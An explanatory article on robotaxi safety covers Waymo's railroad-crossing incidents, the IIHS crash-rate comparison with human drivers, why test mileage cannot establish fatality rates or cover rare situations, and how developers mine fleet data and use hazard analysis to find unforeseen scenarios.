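In Phoenix on 7 January, a Waymo reportedly drove onto the light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks near another train, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*. Nobody was hurt. Light-rail tracks often run along ordinary streets, so the car may have mistaken them for a traffic lane, or its route may have put it there, but the public account isn't detailed enough to tell.

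On 7 March, an empty Waymo in Texas stopped between the lowered arm of a railroad crossing and the tracks as a train went by. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said the lights had only just started to flash and the car could not have stopped before the arm without risking a rear-end collision. MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* quotes Waymo as calling it a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres short of the tracks. Waymo said its cars had crossed railroads safely millions of times, but it paused railroad crossings after the incident.

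According to Waymo, the car saw the lights and understood them. If so, the fault lay in its decision about how to respond. A rough calculation shows how it could have ended up past the arm. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, needs 37.5 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, but less than 19 metres if it brakes twice as hard. If the lights start to flash when the car is 34 metres from the arm and it brakes gently, it stops 3.5 metres past the arm.

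The same decision at a traffic light would leave the front of the car in the crosswalk, which is a nuisance, but at a railroad crossing it leaves the car on the wrong side of the arm with a train coming. Braking harder would have carried some risk from the car behind, but the car would have stopped in a much safer place. Driving across the tracks might also have been safer, depending on how far away the train was.

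The San Diego incident is the least clear. SicurAUTO.it dates it to 16 November 2026, although some outlets put it a day later. A Waymo stopped on the trolley tracks beside a downtown station, and the crossing gates came down around it. The car then reversed through one of the gate arms, breaking it, and moved clear as a train passed.

SicurAUTO.it says no passenger was aboard. But Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, relaying the local station CBS8, cites a security guard who saw two passengers get out as the gates came down. Both accounts can be true if the car was empty by the time it reversed.

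Once the robotaxi had stopped on the tracks, reversing through the gate was probably the right choice, and witnesses in the video thought so too. The mistake was stopping there, and nobody has publicly established why it did. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* attributes it to an apparent wrong turn, which would make it a routing or map problem. SicurAUTO.it says the car entered the crossing without being sure it could clear the other side, which would make it a bad driving decision.

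The city's transit agency is investigating the incident. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that local transportation officials want more local control over how driverless cars operate. According to Mondo, Waymo would not answer questions about the incident and said only that its service continued to operate safely on city streets, with more than half a million rides a week. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies only on press reports and links to no regulator's document.

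### How often do driverless cars crash?

Driverless cars can have incidents like these and still have a low crash rate. The most useful outside estimate comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The paper found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

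The researchers classed an incident as "police-reportable" if, after reading its description, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. Comparing all reported incidents directly would have made the driverless cars look much worse than they are, because companies had to report almost any contact with one to NHTSA throughout the study period, including a scratched bumper. People report far less, and by one estimate more than half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police.

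The study started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. Excluding incidents on private property, cars under manual control and events that weren't really crashes left 736. Only 159 of these seemed reportable, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, 64 of which happened with no human driver in the car. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

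| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because it rests on two crashes. San Francisco deserves more attention, because Waymo's advantage there is only about half the overall figure. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human miles are spread differently across the cities, but this makes almost no difference to the overall figure. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at their own local crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

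The study left out freeways for both groups because Waymo didn't yet drive on them without a human. It couldn't correct for differences in speed limits on the remaining roads, because there were no mileage figures by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes.

Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Only three crashes involved cyclists. Waymo's estimated rate for those was 19 percent higher, but the interval ran from 62 percent lower to well over three times as high, so it is unclear from the study whether Waymo is better or worse around bicycles.

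Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans have doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, similarly limits the finding, saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own earlier analysis, which found 79 percent fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The company's later figures, through the end of 2025, are slightly better, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 83 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian, according to Understanding AI.

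Waymo and the institute reach similar results by different methods, which is encouraging. But the institute relied on Waymo's published mileage and on the companies' own crash descriptions, nearly all of which were partly redacted. The agreement therefore supports Waymo's arithmetic more than its raw data.

### Who caused the serious crashes?

Crash rates include every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. To examine causes, Understanding AI read the reports Waymo submitted between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 on 78 driverless crashes that led to an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

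In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Other vehicles hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12 crashes and ran into a moving one in 12 more. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

In one of the four, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human could have. The car had been driving below the 25 mph limit, but school drop-off was under way and a 15 mph zone began 40 feet away. A careful driver might already have slowed, in which case quick braking doesn't fully answer the criticism.

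In the other three, Waymo's possible mistakes involved stopping or braking. A cyclist hit a Waymo that had stopped in a crosswalk in Palo Alto. In Phoenix, another vehicle rear-ended one that had braked for a dog. In Scottsdale, a teenager opened the door and got out of a Waymo moving at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off.

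Staying put after a collision is usually sensible. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a woman, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. But the Scottsdale car needed to detect that its wheel was on someone's foot, which may be hard to do with sensors that face outward from the car's body.

One of the two crashes without contact with a Waymo happened on a rainy Saturday in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car correctly detected that it should not be on a freeway, but it stopped in a dangerous place, in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two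 people in the truck complained of back pain.

Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's mistakes almost always come from excessive caution. These reports fit that conclusion, but Waymo wrote them, and readers can't easily check what a redacted or brief description omits. The conclusion fits the incidents at emergency scenes less well, since a car that drives into a fire scene isn't being too cautious.

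### What crash counts leave out

A driverless car that blocks an ambulance for three minutes without hitting anything adds to its mileage but not to its crash count. A patient across town may be harmed by the delay, but no crash report will link that harm to the car. Crash counts also leave out the incidents involving the Zoox car in the smoke and the Texas car beside the train. The more often a driverless car stops when it can't handle a situation, the more of its failures will go uncounted, so a crash rate makes a system that stops often look rather better than it is.

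Average crash rates also hide rare situations. At the rate in the IIHS study, a fleet that drives 100 million miles has about 128 police-reportable crashes. If the fleet also blocked 50 fire engines without crashing, the rate would be the same. A situation that always caused a crash, but came up only once in 50 million miles, would add only about two crashes to the total.

The federal reports have also left out more minor crashes since June 2025, when NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one police use. Teoh and colleagues approve of the change because it makes comparisons with human drivers easier. But a low-speed bump against a chain, which costs little to repair, can be an early sign of a perception problem that matters at higher speed.

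Records of stoppages would fill part of the gap, and Waymo has to report them to California's Public Utilities Commission. But according to Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the company has redacted how long its stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb, as confidential information. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes robotaxis on wider grounds. She also complains of Waymos passing stopped school buses and entering freeway construction zones. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who once championed Waymo, is also pressing the state for more transparency and has warned that emergency crews could face a wall of stalled cars.

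Hatlestad also reports that Waymo's cars carried no passengers for nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months. A rate per mile counts these empty miles the same as any others. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis might add traffic that wouldn't otherwise exist. If they do, total injuries could rise even though each mile is safer.

### Why the risk of death is still uncertain

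There were no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless Waymo miles that the IIHS study covers, but this is not strong evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. In the same places and years, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average. If fatal crashes happen independently, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a chance of *e*^−1.1, or about one in three, of having none over that distance.

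When no events have been observed, a standard approximation puts the upper 95 percent limit on the rate at three divided by the mileage. For Waymo, that limit is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate. The data are consistent with Waymo having a fatal crash rate far below that of human drivers or considerably above it. A single fatal crash would have brought its measured rate to roughly the human level.

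Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is a partial substitute for the death rate. Waymo reports 0.02 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.22. This is good evidence that its cars avoid many severe collisions. But the figure doesn't give a separate rate for deaths, and a system could prevent most of the common severe crashes and still have a rare kind of failure that kills someone. Outsiders can't calculate the serious-injury rate for other companies because none publishes enough mileage data.

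## Why can test miles not cover the rare situations?

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to drive it a long way and record what goes wrong. This works for common events such as minor crashes, as the comparison between Waymo and human drivers shows. It works poorly for deaths, which are rare per mile even with human drivers, and for situations that occur only once in many millions of miles.

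### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal event in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^−*np*. When *np* is 3, that chance is about 5 percent. So if a car has driven *n* miles without a fatal event, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper limit, because a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one.

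In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

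Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent takes far more miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Proving that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers takes even more.

| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
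|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower (80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If driverless cars are only 5 percent less deadly than human drivers, the number of test miles needed to show this rises from 11 billion to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, which concentrates on the events most likely to cause trouble.

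### A situation met once in 10 million miles

Developers also need to know whether their tests have included a particular situation, such as smoke from a fire the car can't see. Suppose a car meets this situation once in 10 million miles on average. The chance that it comes up in 1 million test miles is 1 − *e*^−0.1, or 9.5 percent, so the developer will probably release the car without having seen the situation. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will meet it about every two and a half weeks. Waymo's fleet drives roughly that much, at 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

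The developer would have to drive 30 million test miles for a 95 percent chance of meeting the situation at least once. One encounter would not be enough of a test, because a car that copes with smoke at noon may not cope with it at dusk.

Now suppose there are 1,000 situations of this kind, each independent of the others and equally rare. Together they produce one encounter every 10,000 miles, or 400 a week across the fleet. In 1 million test miles, the developer would have about 100 encounters with about 95 different situations. Even if its engineers fixed all 95 perfectly, the cars would still meet an unfixed situation about every 11,000 miles. The developer would have to drive about 99 million test miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting all 1,000 at least once.

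### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

A large fleet can drive 99 million miles, but Koopman argues that real roads may hold too many kinds of surprise for any fleet to meet enough of them. He calls this a heavy tail, another name for the long tail. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that it could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until the car fails and then fixing each failure.

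In the earlier example from Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), both cars start with one surprise per million miles, but the first has 100 kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000. A formula extends the example. Suppose a car has *N* kinds of surprise, each occurring *r* times per mile, and engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it. After *n* miles, the expected rate of surprises is *Nre*^−*rn*. After a billion miles, the first car has less than 0.005 percent of its original rate left, while the second still has 99 percent. Halving the second car's rate would take 69 billion miles, or about 350 years at Waymo's current pace.

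At first, a developer couldn't tell which of these cars it had. After 10 million miles, either car would have had about ten surprises, nearly all different. By 200 million miles, the car with 100 kinds would have surprises about a seventh as often as at the start, but the car with 100,000 kinds would still have them nearly as often as at first.

The argument assumes that much of the risk comes from kinds of situations too rare to meet in testing, and that each fix handles only the kind that prompted it. Koopman's slides present the heavy tail as a conjecture, with a question mark after the phrase. He has since become more confident. In 2026 he wrote that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes and that developers probably won't solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

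The argument would be wrong, or at least much weaker, if the rate of new surprises fell steadily as a fleet drove more miles in the same operational design domain. It would also be weaker if engineers taught the cars to handle one kind of surprise and found that they could now handle many other kinds they had never met. Counting the kinds is less conclusive, because someone has to decide whether smoke from a house fire and steam from a manhole are one kind or two. It is still useful, because the share of kinds seen only once helps to estimate the chance of meeting a new one.

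### The curse of rarity

Even when a fleet has recorded a rare event, its software may learn little from the recording. Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a commentary in *Nature Communications*.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments. For each one, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each example would change the network, and averages the results. This average is called the gradient. Suppose one example in a million is useful for learning to avoid a collision. A batch of 10,000 examples has about a 1 percent chance of containing one. Even then, the changes from the ordinary examples add noise that can hide the effect of the useful one, because they cancel out over many batches but not within a single batch.

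Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that counts only the safety-critical examples. If those are one in a million, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, so it needs about a million times as much data to be equally precise. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to learning about safety on average, and that each affects the network's settings about as strongly as a critical one does. Liu and Feng think the second assumption holds best early in training, when the settings are still random. If critical examples become ten times rarer, the variance becomes only ten times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

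To train a network only on rare events, a developer has to identify them first. According to an earlier version of the paper (Liu and Feng, 2022), crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds. Existing methods for rebalancing data can usually handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one.

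The driver-assistance supplier Mobileye points to another source of noise in *why learning from data gets harder in the tail*. Two good drivers can take different paths through the same intersection, so the training examples conflict even when both are right.

Liu and Feng say that whether the distribution has a long tail isn't essential, because the main difficulty is rarity. That is reasonable for learning from any one event, but the shape matters a great deal to a developer who fixes events one at a time. Such a developer will eventually get through 100 rare kinds of event but may never get through 100,000. Both problems get worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to count or learn from.

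### Why old miles lose value

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the *n* miles, but developers keep changing the software and moving into new cities. Koopman wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience.

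*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. If Waymo replaced its software every week, each version would drive about 4 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the version's death rate would be 0.75 per million miles, nearly 70 times the US rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If a version drove for a whole quarter without a death, the limit would still be five or six times the US rate.

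Disregarding all the old miles seems too harsh, because a corrected map in Austin is unlikely to change how the car brakes in Phoenix. A retrained network is harder to judge, since training that improves its behaviour around school buses could also change how it responds to cyclists. A new city can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same, because it may have light-rail tracks, floods or local driving habits that the old one lacked. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that evidence from autumn and winter may not represent spring and summer, even on the same roads with the same software.

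That paper and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) both use conservative Bayesian inference to give partial weight to miles driven before a change. An assessor starts with some confidence in the car, based on its design and earlier tests, and updates that confidence as miles accumulate. The assessor must also state how the failure rates before and after the change are likely to be related. If several assumptions could fill a gap in the assessor's knowledge, the method uses the one least favourable to the car.

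This can greatly reduce the number of new miles needed, but only if the assessor already has good reason to trust the car. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, stressed this point on the same mailing list. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he wrote that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident the assessor was beforehand.

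### What 300 million miles can establish

In late October 2026, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles (*Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里*, 2026, from the Chinese car-news site 新浪汽车). That exceeds every mileage figure for injuries and crashes in the table above, so Waymo's record is long enough to measure those rates to within about 20 percent, at least as an average over all the software versions and cities it includes.

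Driving 300 million miles is barely enough to test whether the death rate is below the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If there had been no deaths, the upper limit on the rate would be 1.0 per 100 million miles. One death would raise that limit to about 1.6, and two to 2.1.

The comparison depends on the human benchmark as well as the number of crashes. The IIHS study, which left out freeways, found about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles among human drivers in Waymo's cities. By that benchmark, Waymo could have had two fatal crashes and still had a slightly lower rate than human drivers. Koopman warns that human crash rates vary widely with conditions and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison.

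These miles also can't show how a car handles a particular rare situation. A situation that comes up once in 10 million miles would have occurred about 30 times, but one that comes up once in a billion miles has only a 26 percent chance of having occurred. A rival with different sensors and software can't rely on Waymo's record either.

Larger fleets make some of the RAND figures look dated. In the same mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, called the estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years.

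Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow into mass use, not whether a large fleet has proved safe afterwards. He compared this decision with one in aviation, where regulators know that most large airliners have had low accident rates but must decide whether a new type will be an exception. Jones is right about the arithmetic, but a developer can't use miles from a fleet of 100,000 cars to justify putting that fleet on the road.

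### Can large fleets shorten the tail?

The best reply to the heavy-tail argument is that developers don't have to learn about each situation separately. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take only about 25 weeks to cover the 99 million miles in the 1,000-situation example. Developers can also send a fix to every car, whereas a human driver's near miss improves only that driver.

Some improvements also deal with many situations at once. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone aren't enough. Radar can still detect a truck ahead when a camera can't because of low sun, oncoming headlights or a dirty lens, so adding radar helps in all of these situations, including combinations that nobody has tested.

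General-purpose AI models might extend this to decisions. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, hopes that models which combine vision, language and driving actions will give Motional's cars more common sense. Liu and Feng consider a similar approach because people usually learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. They find large language models and models that also interpret images promising, but caution that these can still produce false information.

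Koopman's calculation would change if each fix also worked for even a modest number of related surprises. In a billion miles, the car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise meets about 1,000 of them. If each fix also dealt with 50 related kinds, with no overlap, about half of all the kinds would be gone and the rate of surprises would halve. The strength of the heavy-tail argument therefore depends on how many kinds each fix covers, which a mileage total can't show.

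El Español reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its safety advantage over human drivers has not shrunk as it has expanded. This is encouraging but doesn't refute Koopman. In his example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the rate of surprises per mile stays almost flat however large the fleet becomes, while the total number grows with the mileage. A falling rate of new surprises would be evidence against him.

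Developers can leave some rare situations unsolved if the remaining risk is acceptable, but reaching that point may still require a large improvement. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that many executives would not worry if the bar were 99.9 percent, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997 percent. He didn't say what the percentages measure. If they refer to situations handled correctly, the stricter bar allows about one-thirtieth as many failures.

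In *driving the long tail*, Mobileye accepts that large fleets, simulation and general-purpose models all help, but argues that they address the problem indirectly. It proposes separating the search for failures from the work of fixing them, and automating that search to find whole classes of scenarios in which the software fails.

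## How do developers find situations they did not foresee?

Engineers can look for rare situations by working out from the car's design what could go wrong, before it has driven anywhere, or by searching records of what cars have already encountered. Working from the design can reveal a hazard that no car has encountered yet, but only if the engineers can imagine it. Searching the records finds a situation only if a car has encountered it and something in the record makes it stand out.

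### Reasoning from the design

In a hazard analysis, developers examine how each of a system's functions could lead to harm. They can start with a known weakness. Conrad and Schildbach use the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. On a curved road, the radar detects a slower car ahead too late, so the system brakes too late and hits it. The narrow view is the functional insufficiency, and the slower car on the curve is the triggering condition.

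Engineers who started from lidar's weakness in spray would soon think of heavy rain and trucks on wet freeways. Because both are obvious and serious, the engineers might well stop there and never consider a car wash.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at control instead of weaknesses. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. An action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for braking in a car wash:

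- The car doesn't brake when it should, for instance for a worker clearing a jam.
- It brakes when it shouldn't, on a moving conveyor with another car behind.
- It brakes at the wrong time, for instance when it is already on the pavement beyond the exit.
- It brakes for too long or lets go too soon, for instance by holding the brakes on when the conveyor starts to push.

An analyst who already had car washes in mind would find all of these, but one thinking only of streets would answer the second with a sudden stop on a freeway and move on. The diagram is more likely to lead that analyst to a car wash. Someone who asks what can move the car besides its own motor will think of a tow truck, and might then think of a conveyor.

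Researchers have also used STPA to look for triggering conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a study that did this for lane keeping assistance, and *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions an extension of the method that generates test scenarios. But *UniSTPA* notes that earlier studies mostly analysed the separate modules of conventional systems. An end-to-end network has fewer internal commands to put on the diagram, so analysts have fewer places to ask the four questions.

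Engineers can also go branch by branch through an operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy, a tree that sorts driving conditions into categories such as roads, structures, weather and other road users. The tree would probably include tunnels and heavy rain, which together resemble a car wash, but an engineer would be tempted to discard that combination because it doesn't rain in tunnels. The car wash itself would appear only if the tree had a branch for business premises. Engineers would have found it sooner by listing the errands people run by car.

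### From a fleet log to a test case

Cars record far more than people can watch. Chen and Greer (2026), in *SMc2f*, say that a single self-driving vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour. Developers therefore narrow the data down in stages. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a cloud of mist outside a car wash:

1. A trigger fires. This is a rule that software applies to the log, such as "deceleration above a set value". Other triggers are a driver taking over, a request for remote help, or two models disagreeing about the same scene.
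2. The car uploads a clip. Because it keeps recent data in memory, the clip can include the seconds before the braking.
3. Engineers search the archive for similar clips, using either the clip itself or a description such as "white cloud across the lane". They may find cars that drove through mist without braking, which no trigger had caught.
4. People label the results. They discard false matches, mark the mist and record what the car should have done.
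5. The clips go into training and testing. Engineers hold some back from training, to check whether the new software has learned about mist or only about those clips. They may also turn a few into simulations.

*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a similar process for a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video. The developers ran an early version over millions of unlabelled drives from the dashcam company Nexar and sent every clip that scored above a risk threshold to human annotators. This and a second search for rare events increased the collection from 40,000 labelled videos to 178,500, including 34,900 of hard braking. The developers kept the model's most confident false alarms as examples of what not to flag.

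They needed the second search because the early version was weak on animal crossings, intersections at night and bad weather. A model that often fails to recognise a deer as a risk won't find many more clips of deer.

### Shadow mode and Tesla's triggers

In shadow mode, a developer tests new software in cars that people are driving. The software runs in the background without steering, and a program compares its output with what happens. For example, a network might predict that the car on the right is about to cut in, and three seconds later the program checks whether it did. If the prediction was wrong, the car running the software can upload the clip. Nobody has to label the clip because the program has already checked whether the other car cut in.

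Tesla introduced shadow mode on new Model S and Model X cars to compare human driving with the computer's, as Teslarati reported at the time. The fullest public account of its triggers is a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. By then, Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. In each round of development, they ran the networks silently in customers' cars, examined the predictions and adjusted the triggers. They then turned wrong predictions into new tests, added similar examples to the data and retrained the networks. After seven rounds, they had a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

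Dynamically Typed jokingly proposed a 222nd trigger, for switched-off traffic lights on the back of a moving truck. Hardly anyone would think of that trigger before seeing such a truck, which is the weakness of writing triggers by hand.

Less is public about what Tesla does now. Merritt (2025), in a social-media summary of a talk by Tesla's vice-president of AI, says that the company still uses triggers to capture rare cases such as complex intersections and unpredictable behaviour. He also reports that the fleet can supply 500 years of driving data every day. Watching that much video in real time would take about 550,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so Tesla has to rely almost entirely on the triggers to find rare cases. Merritt doesn't say how many triggers there are or how much they miss.

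In shadow mode, if the software would have braked at a car wash's curtain and the driver rolled on, the log records the disagreement but not what would have happened after the braking. The driver may also have been wrong. A driverless car has no driver to compare with, though the developer can still compare a new version of the software with the one in control.

### Searching by description

A search by description usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a sentence, so that similar content gets similar numbers. Chen and Greer use CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in the same space, to compute an embedding for every video frame in advance. They average the embeddings over a short window of video to get a vector **w**, turn the query into a vector **t**, and calculate the cosine similarity:

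similarity = (**t** · **w**) / (|**t**| |**w**|)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. The system ranks the windows and passes the best ones to a slower, more exact analysis.

This works better for objects than for events. Averaging the frames discards their order, so a car pulling away can look much like one coming to a stop. Models that process the order can have trouble too. *TraVEL* (2026) notes that video-text models often rely on objects and static background, and struggle when two descriptions differ only in the action. In *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding*, Yao, Garg and colleagues (2026) use real driving video to estimate how reliable each of a set of rules about motion is, then combine the rules with text search. Their best result is an 84 percent relative gain in how often the top match is correct.

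*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested how well several methods find events in 1,000 short recordings, using 10,000 descriptions. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of recordings with the event that a method accepts and the share of recordings without it that the method rejects. Guessing scores 50 percent. Comparing CLIP embeddings of each tracked object with the description scored 51 to 55 percent. A language model that translated each description into a small program, built from functions such as "is turning", scored 71.8 percent.

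The programs scored 81.1 percent when they used hand-labelled objects instead of those detected by the perception software, so part of the error came from perception. This is a problem for a method meant to find perception failures, because a program that searches the software's list of objects can't find a pedestrian the software never detected. The programs also failed on rain and darkness, which none of the available functions covered.

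Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these gaps in a 2026 contest that used the same recordings. Their system, described in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, added a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check details such as the road surface and the weather. The system also ran each program on real logs and corrected the program when the results looked wrong. It had the contest's best balanced accuracy, 77.2 percent, for identifying the moments when an event was happening.

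A system with a balanced accuracy of 77 percent would still produce many false alarms when searching for a rare event. Suppose the event occurs in 1,000 out of a million moments, and the system is right 77 percent of the time both when the event is present and when it is absent. It finds 770 of the 1,000 events but also returns about 230,000 false results, so only about one result in 300 is correct. Reviewers can look at the most confident results first, but they can't work out from balanced accuracy alone how many they will need to check.

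### Searching without a description

To write a text query, someone has to name what they are looking for, which is hard when nobody has foreseen it. Some newer methods search for anything unusual instead. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses outlier detection to find objects that differ from most of the data.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores how rare things are in written scene descriptions. The score is the inverse document frequency, usually written log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of scenes and *n* is the number that mention the item. With natural logarithms, something in half of all scenes scores 0.7, and something in 10 out of a million scores 11.5. After a manual check, the developers selected 1,000 rare scenes. The method can find something no engineer thought to search for, but only if the description mentions it.

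A vision-language model can also judge whole scenes. For *nuReasoning* (2026), an automatic evaluator rated clips from 1 (normal driving) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous situations). Experts then accepted 81.7 percent of the clips that passed this screening, which is the screening's precision, and the final dataset has 20,000 clips. Measuring the screening's recall, the share of all rare clips that it found, would require people to check the clips it rejected too.

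Short events are easy to miss. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) reports that the critical part of a collision or near miss often lasts only 5 to 15 frames, and that general-purpose vision-language models do poorly on such events without further training. Small objects are also hard to find. People spent eight months labelling every frame in the *SearchAD* (2026) dataset, drawing more than 513,000 boxes around objects in 90 rare categories, so researchers can count the objects a search misses.

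### Datasets of rare scenes

Most fleet data is private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections. An early one, *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), contains 1,500 images selected from more than a million. The images show almost 6,000 objects that block the car's path or are about to, and that are either of an uncommon kind or unusual examples of a common one.

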